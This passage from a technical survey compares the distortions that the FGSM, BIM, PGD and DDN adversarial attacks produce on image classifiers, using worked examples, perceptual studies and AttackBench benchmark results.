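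Pintor's group acknowledge that FMN matches but does not outperform competing attacks under L2 and L∞, particularly on robust networks whose gradients may be misleading. On one MNIST network with noisy gradients, DDN's median L2 distortion was 0.79 and FMN's was 0.94.

### Later successors

*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by DDN's first author, returns to the penalty approach but avoids the search for C by adjusting the weight in every iteration. The weight rises while the network classifies the image correctly and falls once the network misclassifies it. The paper's attack, ALMA, smooths these changes because sudden jumps in the weight make the perturbation larger. On one MNIST digit, smoothing cut the final L2 distortion from 2.13 to 1.71.

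ALMA needs no projection designed for a particular norm, so it can minimise any differentiable measure of distance. Rony, Granger and colleagues also used it with CIEDE2000, a formula that estimates how different two colours look to people, and with LPIPS, which compares two images by a neural network's responses to them.

Other groups have refined parts of FMN. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) keeps the rule for ε and uses Bayesian optimisation to choose the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule for each network. A fuller study, *HO-FMN* (2024), found that this tuning made the L∞ version competitive with other attacks. For the L0 norm, *σ-zero* (2024) replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation that has a useful gradient. Like DDN, it alternates between finding a misclassification and shrinking the perturbation.

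Researchers still use DDN as a measuring tool. *AEGIS* (2025), which alters 3D facial avatars to hide a person's identity from face recognition, used DDN to estimate how much L2 distortion an attack would need. The estimate averaged about 5.7 over ten people, so the paper tested L2 PGD with budgets of 6 and 12. The estimate was probably too low, since the recognition system still verified 90% of the avatars that DDN had altered.

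The most recent successor, which Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) call APGDmin in *Adversarial Frontiers*, adapts the fixed-budget attack Auto-PGD by changing its budget, or radius, during the search. It sets the first radius from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. After a success, the radius shrinks towards the length of the best perturbation so far, and after a failure it grows. The step size changes in proportion to the radius, whereas DDN's follows the same schedule for every image.

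Scionis and colleagues then used a greedy algorithm to assemble teams of attacks, adding at each step the one that gave the largest improvement for the computation it used. For L2, the algorithm selected ALMA, APGDmin and PDGD but not DDN or FMN, which were also candidates. It did select FMN for the other three norms. An attack that is strong on its own can be left out because the algorithm favors attacks that succeed where the rest of the team does badly.

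## Why do the four attacks produce different distortions?

An attack's distortion depends on the norm it uses, on whether it uses a fixed perturbation budget or minimises distortion, and on how accurately it searches. FGSM and DDN differ in all three respects, so all three can contribute to a gap between their distortions.

| Attack | Usual norm | Objective | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞ | highest loss within a budget | one step |
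| BIM | L∞ | highest loss within a budget | many steps from the original image |
| PGD | L∞ or L2 | highest loss within a budget | many steps from random starts |
| DDN | L2 | smallest perturbation that causes an error | many steps, with a length that adjusts |

Two small examples separate the causes. In the first, the score is linear and every attack finds its optimum, so the distortions differ only because of the norm and the objective. In the second, the score is curved, and most of the difference comes from how each attack searches.

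### A linear score with 100 inputs

Suppose a classifier has 100 inputs and two classes, and ignore the limits on valid pixel values. The score for the true class is

z = 10.9 − 10δ₁ − (δ₂ + … + δ₁₀₀)

and the label stays correct while z is positive. The first input counts ten times as much as any other.

The sign step, which is the best choice under L∞, changes every input by the same amount t and lowers the score by 109t. The label changes at t = 0.1, where the L2 length is 0.1 × √100 = 1.0.

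The normalised-gradient step, the best choice under L2, reaches the decision boundary at a length of 10.9/√199 = 0.773. It changes the first input by 0.548 and each of the others by 0.0548. The change to the first input is more than five times the 0.1 per input that is enough under L∞.

For a linear score with weights w and d inputs, the smallest L∞ perturbation is longer in L2 than the smallest L2 perturbation by a factor of

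√d · ‖w‖₂ / ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The factor is 1 if all the weights have the same size, about 1.25 if they follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and close to √d if one weight dwarfs the rest. Here it is 1.29.

The objective makes a bigger difference. With a budget of 0.3, FGSM changes every input by 0.3, although 0.1 would be enough. BIM with α = 0.04 reaches the same point after eight steps, and PGD reaches it after at most 15 steps, because a larger change always raises the loss.

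| Perturbation | First input | Each other input | L2 length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest under L∞ | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0 |
| FGSM, or a full run of BIM or PGD, ε = 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 3.000 | −21.8 |
| BIM stopped at its first success | 0.120 | 0.120 | 1.200 | −2.2 |
| L2 PGD, ε = 3 | 2.127 | 0.213 | 3.000 | −31.4 |
| Smallest under L2 (DDN's target) | 0.548 | 0.055 | 0.773 | 0 |

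The row for L2 PGD separates the effect of the norm from the effect of the objective. Switching to L2 does not shorten the perturbation, because the attack still uses its whole budget to push the score further down.

DDN has the right direction from its first step, so it only has to find the length. It tries lengths of 1.05, 0.998, 0.948, 0.900, 0.855 and 0.812, all of which change the label. The next length, 0.772, is slightly too short, so DDN lengthens the perturbation to 0.810. It then closes in on the boundary as it did on the three-pixel classifier, and at iteration 46 it changes the label with a length of 0.7728, within 0.02% of the minimum.

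### A curved score with two inputs

Now let a and b be the changes to two inputs, and suppose that the classifier keeps the correct label while

g = 0.9 − 4a − b + 8a²

is positive. Raising b always lowers g. Raising a lowers it only up to a = 0.25.

At the original image, the gradient signs lead FGSM to increase a and b equally, so it moves along the diagonal a = b. The linear approximation predicts an error at a budget of 0.18. But on the diagonal, g = 0.9 − 5ε + 8ε², which has a minimum of about 0.119 at ε = 0.3125, so FGSM fails at every budget. The one-step L2 version also fails, because g never falls below 0.335 along the initial gradient.

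BIM can turn. With α = 0.1 and a budget of 0.5, it proceeds as follows:

| Step | a | b | g | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.283 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.424 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.447 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.08 | 0.583 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.08 | 0.539 |

The label changes at step 5, at an L2 length of 0.583. The smallest possible L2 length is about 0.463, at (0.217, 0.409).

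Very little of this gap comes from the norm. The smallest L∞ perturbation, (0.25, 0.4), has an L2 length of 0.472, which is 2% above the minimum. BIM misses it because steps of 0.1 keep jumping over a = 0.25. With a budget of 0.41, an adversarial example exists at (0.25, 0.41), but BIM alternates between a = 0.2 and a = 0.3, where g is 0.01, and never succeeds. Smaller steps help. With α = 0.04 and a budget of 0.5, BIM first succeeds at (0.28, 0.44), with an L2 length of 0.522.

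DDN searches for the point at 0.463. Its early steps have lengths close to 1, which is far too long for such a small problem, so they overshoot the right direction. The direction can settle only once the step size falls below about 0.23, roughly 70 iterations into a run of 100.

### Converting between the norms

For a perturbation of d pixel values, the two norms limit each other:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

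A perturbation's L2 length equals its L∞ size if only one value changes, and is √d times its L∞ size if all d values in the image change by the same amount. An L∞ budget of ε therefore allows an L2 length of up to ε√d, which grows with the size of the image.

| Images | Pixel values d | √d | L∞ budget | Largest L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
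| ImageNet, 299 × 299 | 268,203 | 517.9 | 4/255 | 8.12 |

An L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 lets an attack change one pixel value by 127 grey levels, or all of them by 2.3 each.

FGSM normally reaches the upper limit on L2 distortion for a given L∞ distortion, and iterative attacks usually fall short of it. *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, by Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli, lists measurements for a few CIFAR-10 images. A one-step image with an L∞ distortion of 0.03 has an L2 distortion of 1.66, which equals the limit. Two PGD images with L∞ distortions of 0.05 and 0.10 have L2 distortions of 2.25 and 4.08, roughly 80% and 75% of their limits.

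DDN's median L2 distortion on an undefended CIFAR-10 network is 0.133, about a thirteenth of the 1.74 that FGSM uses at 8/255. Most of that gap probably arises because DDN minimizes distortion, whereas FGSM uses a fixed budget. In Dong, Fu and colleagues' benchmark, the median smallest L∞ budget that BIM needs on an undefended CIFAR-10 network is 0.002, which allows an L2 distortion of at most 0.11. This suggests that an L∞ attack can produce perturbations about as short as DDN's when its budget is no larger than necessary. It does not show that BIM finds shorter perturbations than DDN, because the networks differ and 0.002 is a rounded figure.

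### The causes on real networks

*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) compared FGSM, BIM, L2 PGD and DDN on the same three undefended networks. For each fixed-budget attack, it tried several budgets and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image, which removes part of the difference in objective between these attacks and DDN. The table gives the mean L2 length of the successful perturbations after rounding pixel values to whole grey levels. The iterative attacks used 100 gradient computations per run.

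| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.80 | 5.65 | 9.18 |
| BIM | 3.23 | 3.53 | 4.90 |
| L2 PGD | 1.74 | 0.60 | 1.85 |
| DDN | 1.41 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

FGSM succeeded on 99%, 95% and 88% of the images, and the other attacks on practically all of them.

FGSM and BIM share a norm and an objective, so the 1.6- to 1.9-fold difference in their distortions comes from how they search. L2 PGD and DDN share a norm and take similar steps, but DDN adjusts the perturbation's length for each image, while PGD had only a limited set of budgets. DDN's perturbations were 19% shorter than PGD's on MNIST and 77% shorter on ImageNet, even though PGD's repeated runs used more computation in total.

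On CIFAR-10, BIM's perturbations are almost six times as long in L2 as those of L2 PGD. The difference in norm would account for a factor of only about 1.25 if the weights were normally distributed, so the settings may explain much of the gap. BIM's mean L2 length was 3.53, and a perturbation of that length requires an L∞ distortion of at least 0.064, about 30 times the median that Dong, Fu and colleagues found for BIM. Zhang and colleagues used BIM steps of 0.08, or 20 grey levels, which are too coarse to find a small perturbation. Raising the number of iterations from 20 to 100 lowered the mean length only from 3.54 to 3.53.

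The norm also affects where the changes fall. *Uncovering Distortion Differences* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared three L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, including Carlini and Wagner's. On a picture of a horse, 96% of the Carlini–Wagner perturbation lay inside a box around the animal, compared with 69% and 80% for the other two attacks, which don't use gradients. A sample of 50 images showed the same tendency. As in the linear example, an L2 attack changes pixels most where the gradient is large, which is usually on the object. PGD's L∞ perturbations, by contrast, looked cluttered.

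Wang and colleagues also attribute the concentration to the starting point, because an attack that begins at the original image starts with no unnecessary changes in the background. When they started the Carlini–Wagner attack from a random misclassified image, its perturbation was less concentrated on the object.

### How far past the decision boundary each attack ends

In *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, Li, Wang and Wu (2020) measured the length of the loss gradient at adversarial images, using the label the network predicted for each image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this length clearly separated clean images from L2 adversarial images, but not from L∞ ones. They explain that L2 attacks such as DDN end close to the decision boundary, where the gradient is large, while L∞ attacks usually end further away.

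In the linear example, the gradient of the loss for the predicted label is the weight vector, whose length is 14.1, multiplied by the probability of the other class. On the boundary, that probability is one half, so the gradient's length is 7.1. At FGSM's end point, where the score is −21.8, the probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the gradient is almost zero.

The attacks' objectives explain the difference better than their norms do, although Li and colleagues attribute it to the norm. The three L2 attacks they name, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and DDN, all search for a small perturbation, while FGSM and PGD both use up a budget. In the linear example, L2 PGD with a budget of 3 would end even further past the boundary than FGSM does. An L∞ attack that minimised its distortion would end on the boundary.

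### Early stopping

An attacker can shorten the perturbation from BIM or PGD by stopping at the first misclassified image. In the linear example, this lowers BIM's L2 length from 3.0 to 1.2. The remaining 0.2 above 1.0 is overshoot from the last step, which a smaller α would reduce. Stopping early doesn't help FGSM because it produces no intermediate images.

The first successful perturbation is not always the shortest. In the curved example, BIM first succeeds with a perturbation of length 0.583, and one more step shortens it to 0.539. A safer rule is to run the attack to the end, check every image along the way and keep the misclassified one closest to the original, as DDN does.

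PGD benefits less than BIM because its random start already has a considerable length. If each change is uniform between −ε and ε, the expected squared change is ε²/3, so the typical starting length is

ε√(d/3)

In the linear example with ε = 0.3, PGD's random start has an L2 length of 1.73, more than twice the smallest L2 length. If a run succeeds at the third step of 0.04, its perturbation typically has a length of about 1.9. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, the starting length is about 1.0, more than seven times DDN's median. Later steps can undo some of the random changes, but sign steps leave most of them in place if the attack stops early.

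Two papers can therefore report very different L2 lengths for "PGD" at the same ε, even if the attacks succeed equally often.

### Clipping to the valid range

Clipping shortens a perturbation when the attack would push a pixel value below 0 or above 1. Most MNIST pixels are pure black, so FGSM cannot darken them. If half of an image's pixels are already at a limit and the sign step would push them past it, clipping leaves those pixels unchanged, and the perturbation's L2 length at ε = 0.3 falls from 8.4 to 5.9.

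Clipping can also lengthen the smallest perturbation by blocking the most useful change. Suppose the first input in the linear example starts at 0.8, so it can rise by only 0.2 instead of the 0.548 in the L2 solution. The other 99 inputs must then rise by 0.090 each, and the smallest L2 length grows from 0.773 to 0.917. The L∞ solution raises the first input by only 0.1, so clipping doesn't change it and its L2 length stays at 1.0. The L2 solution is then 8% shorter than the L∞ solution, down from 23% without clipping.

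### Rounding to whole grey levels

Saving an adversarial image in an ordinary file rounds its pixel values to whole grey levels. *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) calls adversarial perturbations "fragile signals" because rounding can destroy their effect on the classifier.

Rounding pixels to whole levels doesn't alter FGSM's changes at a budget of 8/255, because each change is already a whole number of levels. A budget written as 0.031 is 7.9 levels, so rounding a full-size change to 8 puts it slightly over the limit. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding rarely affected FGSM's success at ε = 0.1, a change of about 25 levels.

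Short perturbations are more delicate. Zhang and colleagues worked out the expected effect of rounding on a change in a random direction. For a large change of length ρ, each pixel value adds an independent rounding error, and the expected squared length becomes

ρ² + d/(12 × 255²)

For a 299 × 299 colour image, the second term is 0.34, so a change of length 3 grows by only 2%, to 3.06. The formula doesn't hold for small changes, because most values then round back to their originals. At this image size, rounding erases almost all of a change shorter than 0.1.

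An attack that rounds in every iteration can therefore waste iterations if its steps are too short. But unlike an attack that rounds only at the end, it can also correct errors from earlier rounding. Zhang and colleagues tested both options with their attack, boundary projection, which first crosses the decision boundary and then moves along it to reduce the distortion. On ImageNet with 100 gradient computations, the mean L2 distortion was 1.43 with rounding at the end and 0.32 with rounding in every iteration. Adjusting the step lengths to allow for rounding lowered it to 0.28.

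Their ImageNet results with and without rounding show how unevenly it affects the attacks:

| Attack | Mean L2, real numbers | Mean L2, whole grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 3.02 | 9.18 |
| BIM | 4.47 | 4.90 |
| L2 PGD | 1.11 | 1.85 |
| DDN | 0.28 | 0.43 |

Rounding lengthened DDN's perturbations by about half, but on CIFAR-10 it raised DDN's mean only from 0.20 to 0.21. CIFAR-10 images have fewer pixels, so a perturbation of the same length changes each pixel more, and rounding affects it less. FGSM's mean tripled on ImageNet, probably because rounding either keeps all of its changes or removes them all. If ε is below half a grey level, rounding restores the original image, so images that had needed only a tiny ε now need a larger one. The success rates also differ slightly between the two columns, and L2 PGD's rose from 95% to 100%.

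### Image-quality measures

Because ε means different things in different attacks, some researchers compare the finished images rather than their ε values. *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (2021) varies the budgets of FGSM, its L2 version and PGD, and compares image quality with the share of images that fool the network.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, is the L2 length on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values from 0 to 1,

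PSNR = 20 log₁₀(√d / ‖δ‖₂)

in decibels, and higher values mean a closer match. A CIFAR-10 image from FGSM at 8/255 scores 30.1, and one with DDN's median distortion scores 52.4. Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares patterns of brightness and contrast in small regions, and identical images score 1. On LPIPS, the neural-network comparison that ALMA can also minimise, identical images score 0. According to *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, LPIPS agrees better with human vision than the traditional measures do.

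PGD usually distorts images less than FGSM by these measures. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ₁-Distance Predicates* (2025) applied both attacks to 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. At strengths that badly degraded the pictures, the mean LPIPS was 0.56 for FGSM and 0.45 for PGD. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) used the two attacks against similarity measures instead of classifiers and also found that PGD had a higher PSNR. Many of PGD's pixel changes stayed below 0.01, while FGSM needed a larger change at every pixel.

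The measures are less useful for recognising an attack. Puccetti and colleagues applied 12 attacks in 222 configurations to 100 CIFAR-10 images, computed 12 measures for each result and used an algorithm to group the images. FGSM, BIM and PGD tended to be grouped together, as their shared sign step would suggest, but most of the other attacks formed no clear groups. When they used the measures to predict whether two detectors would detect an attack, PGD's results did not predict those of other attacks, or vice versa.

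### Do people notice the difference?

The largest direct test of the norms against human judgement comes from Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*. They altered 12 ImageNet pictures with six attacks, including FGSM, BIM and PGD but not DDN, at five strengths each. Eighteen people saw each of the 360 results beside the original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The table shows how closely several measures followed the average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement:

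| Measure | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| MAD | 0.977 | 0.973 |

MAD (most apparent distortion), a measure built on a model of human vision, did best of the 18 measures the group tested.

Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable for judging adversarial examples. Their results support this for L∞ but hardly for L2, which ranked the images better than SSIM did. L2's rank correlation equals PSNR's because the two measures always rank pictures of the same size identically. The images also ranged from flawless to ruined, which makes high correlations easier to reach than if all the distortions had been barely visible. All the perturbations were noise-like, whereas Sen and colleagues' experiment, described in the first section, included a uniform brightness shift, on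 which L2 failed badly.

Whether people notice a given L∞ budget depends on the attack, the pictures and the task. Kurakin and colleagues limited their later experiments to 16 grey levels because they saw such changes as slight noise at most. Later studies with volunteers disagree even about eight levels:

- In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged bird photographs one at a time. They recognised more than 80% of the altered pictures at 8/255 and most of them at 4/255, but did poorly at smaller budgets.
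- In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers tried to pick the altered picture from pairs of face photographs. They were right 61% of the time at 8/255, and at 4/255 they did no better than chance.
- In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people flagged only 27% of altered pictures at eight levels and 42% at 16. The attack was one designed for models that process both images and text.

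The 2026 paper also compared four attacks at the same L∞ budget of 16 levels. Ten participants each saw 40 altered pictures and chose the 20 that looked most perturbed. They chose 84% of one attack's pictures, 54% of another's and about 30% of the pictures from each of the other two. None of the four was FGSM, BIM, PGD or DDN, but the result shows that perturbations with the same L∞ budget can differ greatly in visibility.

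Measured image quality falls as the budget grows. *RAID* (2025), a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports a mean LPIPS of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255, while SSIM falls from 0.85 to 0.63 to 0.47. *RAID* does not call even its 8/255 perturbations imperceptible, because a good score on either measure does not prove that people see no difference.

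No comparable study has tested DDN's perturbations on viewers. Zhang and colleagues show the ImageNet picture that their own attack had to distort most, alongside the versions produced by FGSM, BIM, L2 PGD and DDN. FGSM's perturbation had the greatest L2 distortion and DDN's had the greatest L∞ distortion, which is consistent with the linear example. They report that none of the perturbations was visible.

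## Which attack finds the smallest perturbations when all are tested alike?

With equal computation, DDN finds the smallest L2 perturbations of the four attacks. Under L∞, BIM and PGD perform almost equally well. FGSM does much worse in L∞, as does its one-step counterpart in L2. The main evidence comes from AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues built because papers on new attacks use different models, code and amounts of computation, which makes their results hard to compare.

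AttackBench tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks, drawn from six public libraries and the attacks' original code. It runs them untargeted on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and on 5,000 random ImageNet images. Of the five CIFAR-10 networks, one is undefended and two are adversarially trained. Another has a certified defence, which makes it possible to prove that small perturbations cannot change some labels. The fifth masks its gradients, which makes them a poor guide for an attack. Of the four ImageNet networks, one is undefended and three are adversarially trained.

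### Equal computation and the budget search

Each attack may make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes together, so an attack that needs one of each per step can take 1,000 steps. A wrapper around the network counts the passes and saves the misclassified image closest to the original, because many implementations return only the last image they reach. Once the passes run out, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but makes no further progress.

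DDN needs no other preparation, but FGSM, BIM and PGD need a budget, so Cinà's group searched for the smallest budget at which each attack succeeds on each image. The search starts at an L2 budget of 1 or an L∞ budget of one grey level. It doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success. Once one budget has failed and another has succeeded, it repeatedly tries the midpoint between them. The search runs the attack ten times in total.

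Suppose an attack fools the network on an image at any L∞ budget of 2.7 grey levels or more. The search then goes as follows:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.625 | 2.688 | 2.719 | 2.703 |
| Success? | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

The final budget is about 0.1% too large. But because the search requires several runs, BIM and PGD get only about 100 steps in each, while DDN can use all 1,000 in a single run.

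The search also assumes that if an attack succeeds at one budget, it will succeed at every larger one. FGSM can violate this assumption because it tests only one image at each budget. PGD can violate it when an unlucky random start makes the attack fail, and the search then tries only larger budgets.

### The optimality score

To compare attacks, Cinà and colleagues plot robust accuracy against distortion. Accuracy falls sooner under a stronger attack, so the area under its curve is smaller. They compare this area with that of a reference attack, which they assemble by taking the smallest perturbation that any implementation found for each image:

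score = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the network's clean accuracy, and ε₀ is the smallest distortion at which the reference has fooled the network on every image. A and A* are the areas under the attack's and the reference's curves from zero to ε₀. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%.

Each area equals the average distortion over all images, with any distortion above ε₀ counted as ε₀. For example, if the network misclassifies one of five images without an attack, then ρ = 0.8. If the reference distortions for the other four are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, then ε₀ = 0.4 and ρε₀ = 0.32.

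| Attack | Distortions on the four images | Area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.20 | 100% |
| A | 0.1, 0.25, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.21 | 92% |
| B | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.28 | 33% |

Attack B's perturbations are all twice as long as necessary, but it scores 33% rather than 50% because the score depends heavily on ε₀, which is determined by the hardest image. If that image needs five times the average distortion, an attack whose perturbations are all 10% too long still scores about 97.5%. A gap of two or three points near the top of the ranking can therefore mean a noticeable difference in distortion.

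### The results

An attack's final score is its average over the networks. The table includes APGD (Auto-PGD), which adjusts its step size as it runs. "One step" means FGSM under L∞ and its normalised-gradient version under L2. L2 BIM repeats the normalised-gradient step, starting from the original image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, L2 | ImageNet, L2 | CIFAR-10, L∞ | ImageNet, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
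| DDN | 92.9 | 98.6 | – | – |
| APGD | 92.9 | 95.9 | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| BIM | 88.3 | 97.3 | 94.6 | 98.0 |
| PGD | 83.0 | – | 93.2 | – |
| One step | 37.9 | – | 62.9 | – |

A dash means that the attack does not support the norm or that the published summary gives no score. The L2 scores of BIM and PGD on CIFAR-10 are averages over the five networks for the best implementation of each.

The ImageNet scores are higher partly because the reference was easier to match. The L2 reference for CIFAR-10 drew on 42 implementations. To save computation, the researchers ran only nine on ImageNet, leaving out some that had done poorly on CIFAR-10.

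The Foolbox library includes all four attacks, so its versions allow a closer comparison on the CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | DDN, L2 | BIM, L2 | PGD, L2 | One step, L2 | BIM, L∞ | PGD, L∞ | FGSM, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0 | 97.4 | 93.6 | 45.5 | 98.4 | 95.4 | 56.2 |
| Certified defence | 88.7 | 71.5 | 60.6 | 45.6 | 95.1 | 93.4 | 84.1 |
| Adversarially trained, for unseen attacks | 97.9 | 95.0 | 87.3 | 25.6 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 62.1 |
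| Masked gradients | 83.2 | 82.2 | 70.6 | 38.6 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 51.8 |
| Adversarially trained, with data augmentation | 96.6 | 95.3 | 86.4 | 35.9 | 98.0 | 94.6 | 60.3 |

DDN beat L2 BIM on every network, but by less than 1.5 points on three of the five. It also scored highest of the L2 attacks on all four ImageNet networks. The tie with APGD on CIFAR-10 arose because DDN led by 7.6 points on the certified network but trailed by 9.6 on the one with masked gradients.

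DDN was not the best attack on every network. ALMA, the later penalty attack by DDN's first author, beat it on both the undefended CIFAR-10 network, with a score of 98.9, and the one trained with data augmentation, with 98.4. But ALMA scored only 62.5 on the network trained for unseen attacks and 37.6 on the one with masked gradients, and these two results kept it out of the top five. DDN's average was high in large part because its scores were consistent across networks.

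PGD also does much better with the budget search than it did in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, where its L2 perturbations on CIFAR-10 were almost three times as long as DDN's. AttackBench finely tuned PGD's budget for each image, and PGD scored within five points of DDN on the undefended network. The networks and settings differ, but much of PGD's earlier disadvantage probably came from coarsely chosen budgets.

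BIM found smaller perturbations than PGD on all five networks in both norms, although PGD is usually considered the stronger attack. PGD's random start adds distortion, which may be one reason. But each attack ran with its own default settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the random start.

### What success rates hide

The success rates show almost none of these differences. On CIFAR-10, DDN and PGD succeeded on 100% of images, BIM on 99.9% and FGSM on 97.6%. Cinà's group counted a success at any distortion, and the search kept doubling the allowed distortion until an attack worked or no runs were left. With enough distortion, nearly any attack can change the label, even if it ruins the picture. The success rate is still a useful check for bugs, since an attack with no limit on distortion should rarely fail.

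The certified network classifies only 39% of clean images correctly. Images it already misclassifies count as successes, so an attack that changes nothing would have a success rate of 61% on this network.

FGSM used 40 forward and 20 backward passes per image, while DDN, BIM and PGD used about 1,000 of each. More passes would hardly have helped FGSM, because they could only have located the best budget more precisely along the same line.

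### The same attack in different libraries

The choice of software can matter more than the choice of attack. L2 BIM scored 97.4 on the undefended CIFAR-10 network in Foolbox but 34.2 in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Averaged over the five networks, ART's version scored 22.6, well below the 37.9 for the one-step method that BIM is meant to improve on.

This may be because AttackBench scored an L∞ attack by its L2 distortion. ART implements BIM as an L∞ attack, as described in the section on PGD, but AttackBench lists it only under L2. ART's PGD, which supports L2, scored 96.1 on the same network.

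L2 PGD also varied widely between libraries. On the network trained with data augmentation, it scored 94.9 in TorchAttacks and 29.4 in AdvLib. Under L∞, however, AdvLib's PGD had the highest average of any PGD implementation, so a library that works well in one norm may not work well in another. FGSM can vary much less between implementations, and all five L∞ versions each averaged 62.9.

Cinà and colleagues traced the differences between APGD implementations to particular settings. Under the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9 in the original code but about 26 in ART. ART starts the attack from five random points instead of one, which uses up the passes before the search can try smaller budgets. Under L2 on ImageNet, the original code, which used cross-entropy, scored 36.2, while AdvLib's version, whose default loss is based on differences between logits, scored 95.9.

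DDN's lead also depends on a setting. AdvLib has two versions of DDN. One is labelled DDN-NQ, apparently for "no quantisation", meaning that it does not round pixel values to whole grey levels. It scored almost the same as Foolbox's DDN on every network. The other AdvLib version averaged 88.5 on CIFAR-10, about the same as BIM. Its score fell furthest, to 82.4, on the adversarially trained network with the shortest perturbations, where rounding matters most. DDN's first place therefore applies to perturbations stored as real numbers and may not hold for ordinary image files.

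Libraries also affect running time. Foolbox's L∞ BIM took about two and a half times as long as AdvLib's PGD for nearly the same number of passes. This is probably because only AdvLib lets each image in a batch have its own budget. When the researchers processed one image at a time, the two attacks took almost equal time.

### What the strongest attacks have in common

Cinà and colleagues find that nearly all of the top attacks normalise or project the gradient, so the length of a step does not depend on how steep the loss is. Most also shrink their steps during the run, either on a fixed schedule, like DDN's cosine curve, or when progress stalls. None of the first-placed attacks uses a fixed step size. Few of the top attacks use Adam or momentum, which both reuse past gradients.

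Both features are plausible causes of small distortions. Fixed steps keep jumping over the best point, as the curved example in the previous section showed. But the evidence comes from comparing complete attacks, which also differ in their losses, starting points and search rules. FGSM also normalises its gradient, by taking the sign, and still does badly. BIM and PGD normally keep a fixed step size within a run, yet they came third and fourth under L∞ on CIFAR-10. The budget search may have helped them, since steps set as a fraction of the budget shrink whenever the search tries a smaller budget. An experiment that changed one feature at a time would be a better test.

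### How far to trust the ranking

AttackBench ranks attacks with the default settings their libraries supply, apart from necessary changes such as fitting the Carlini–Wagner attack into 2,000 passes. This is realistic for users who do not tune their attacks, but a low score may reflect poor defaults instead of a weak algorithm.

The reference is also only the best result of the attacks tested. Smaller perturbations may exist, and a new attack that finds them would lower the other attacks' scores. No implementation matched the reference on every image, so the attacks miss different adversarial examples.

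Jérôme Rony is a joint first author of AttackBench and the first author of DDN. Other members of the AttackBench team created FMN and σ-zero, the top attack for the L0 norm. The team's choice of networks and of a 1,000-step limit could favour methods they know well. But they published their code and the CIFAR-10 scores for each network, and some of their own attacks did badly, including ALMA on two networks.

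Some published scores for failed attacks contradict the definition. TorchAttacks' L2 version of APGD made one forward pass per image on the undefended CIFAR-10 network and computed no gradients. Its success rate of 5.2% equals the network's error rate on clean images, so the attack achieved nothing and should score 0, but the table gives it 66.2. The scores of attacks with low success rates are therefore unreliable. This problem should not affect the comparison of DDN, BIM, PGD and FGSM, which succeeded on nearly every image.

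### Tests since AttackBench

No later test on this scale has compared the smallest perturbations found by all four attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) again names DDN and APGD among the most consistent attacks, but it summarises the AttackBench experiments without adding new ones.

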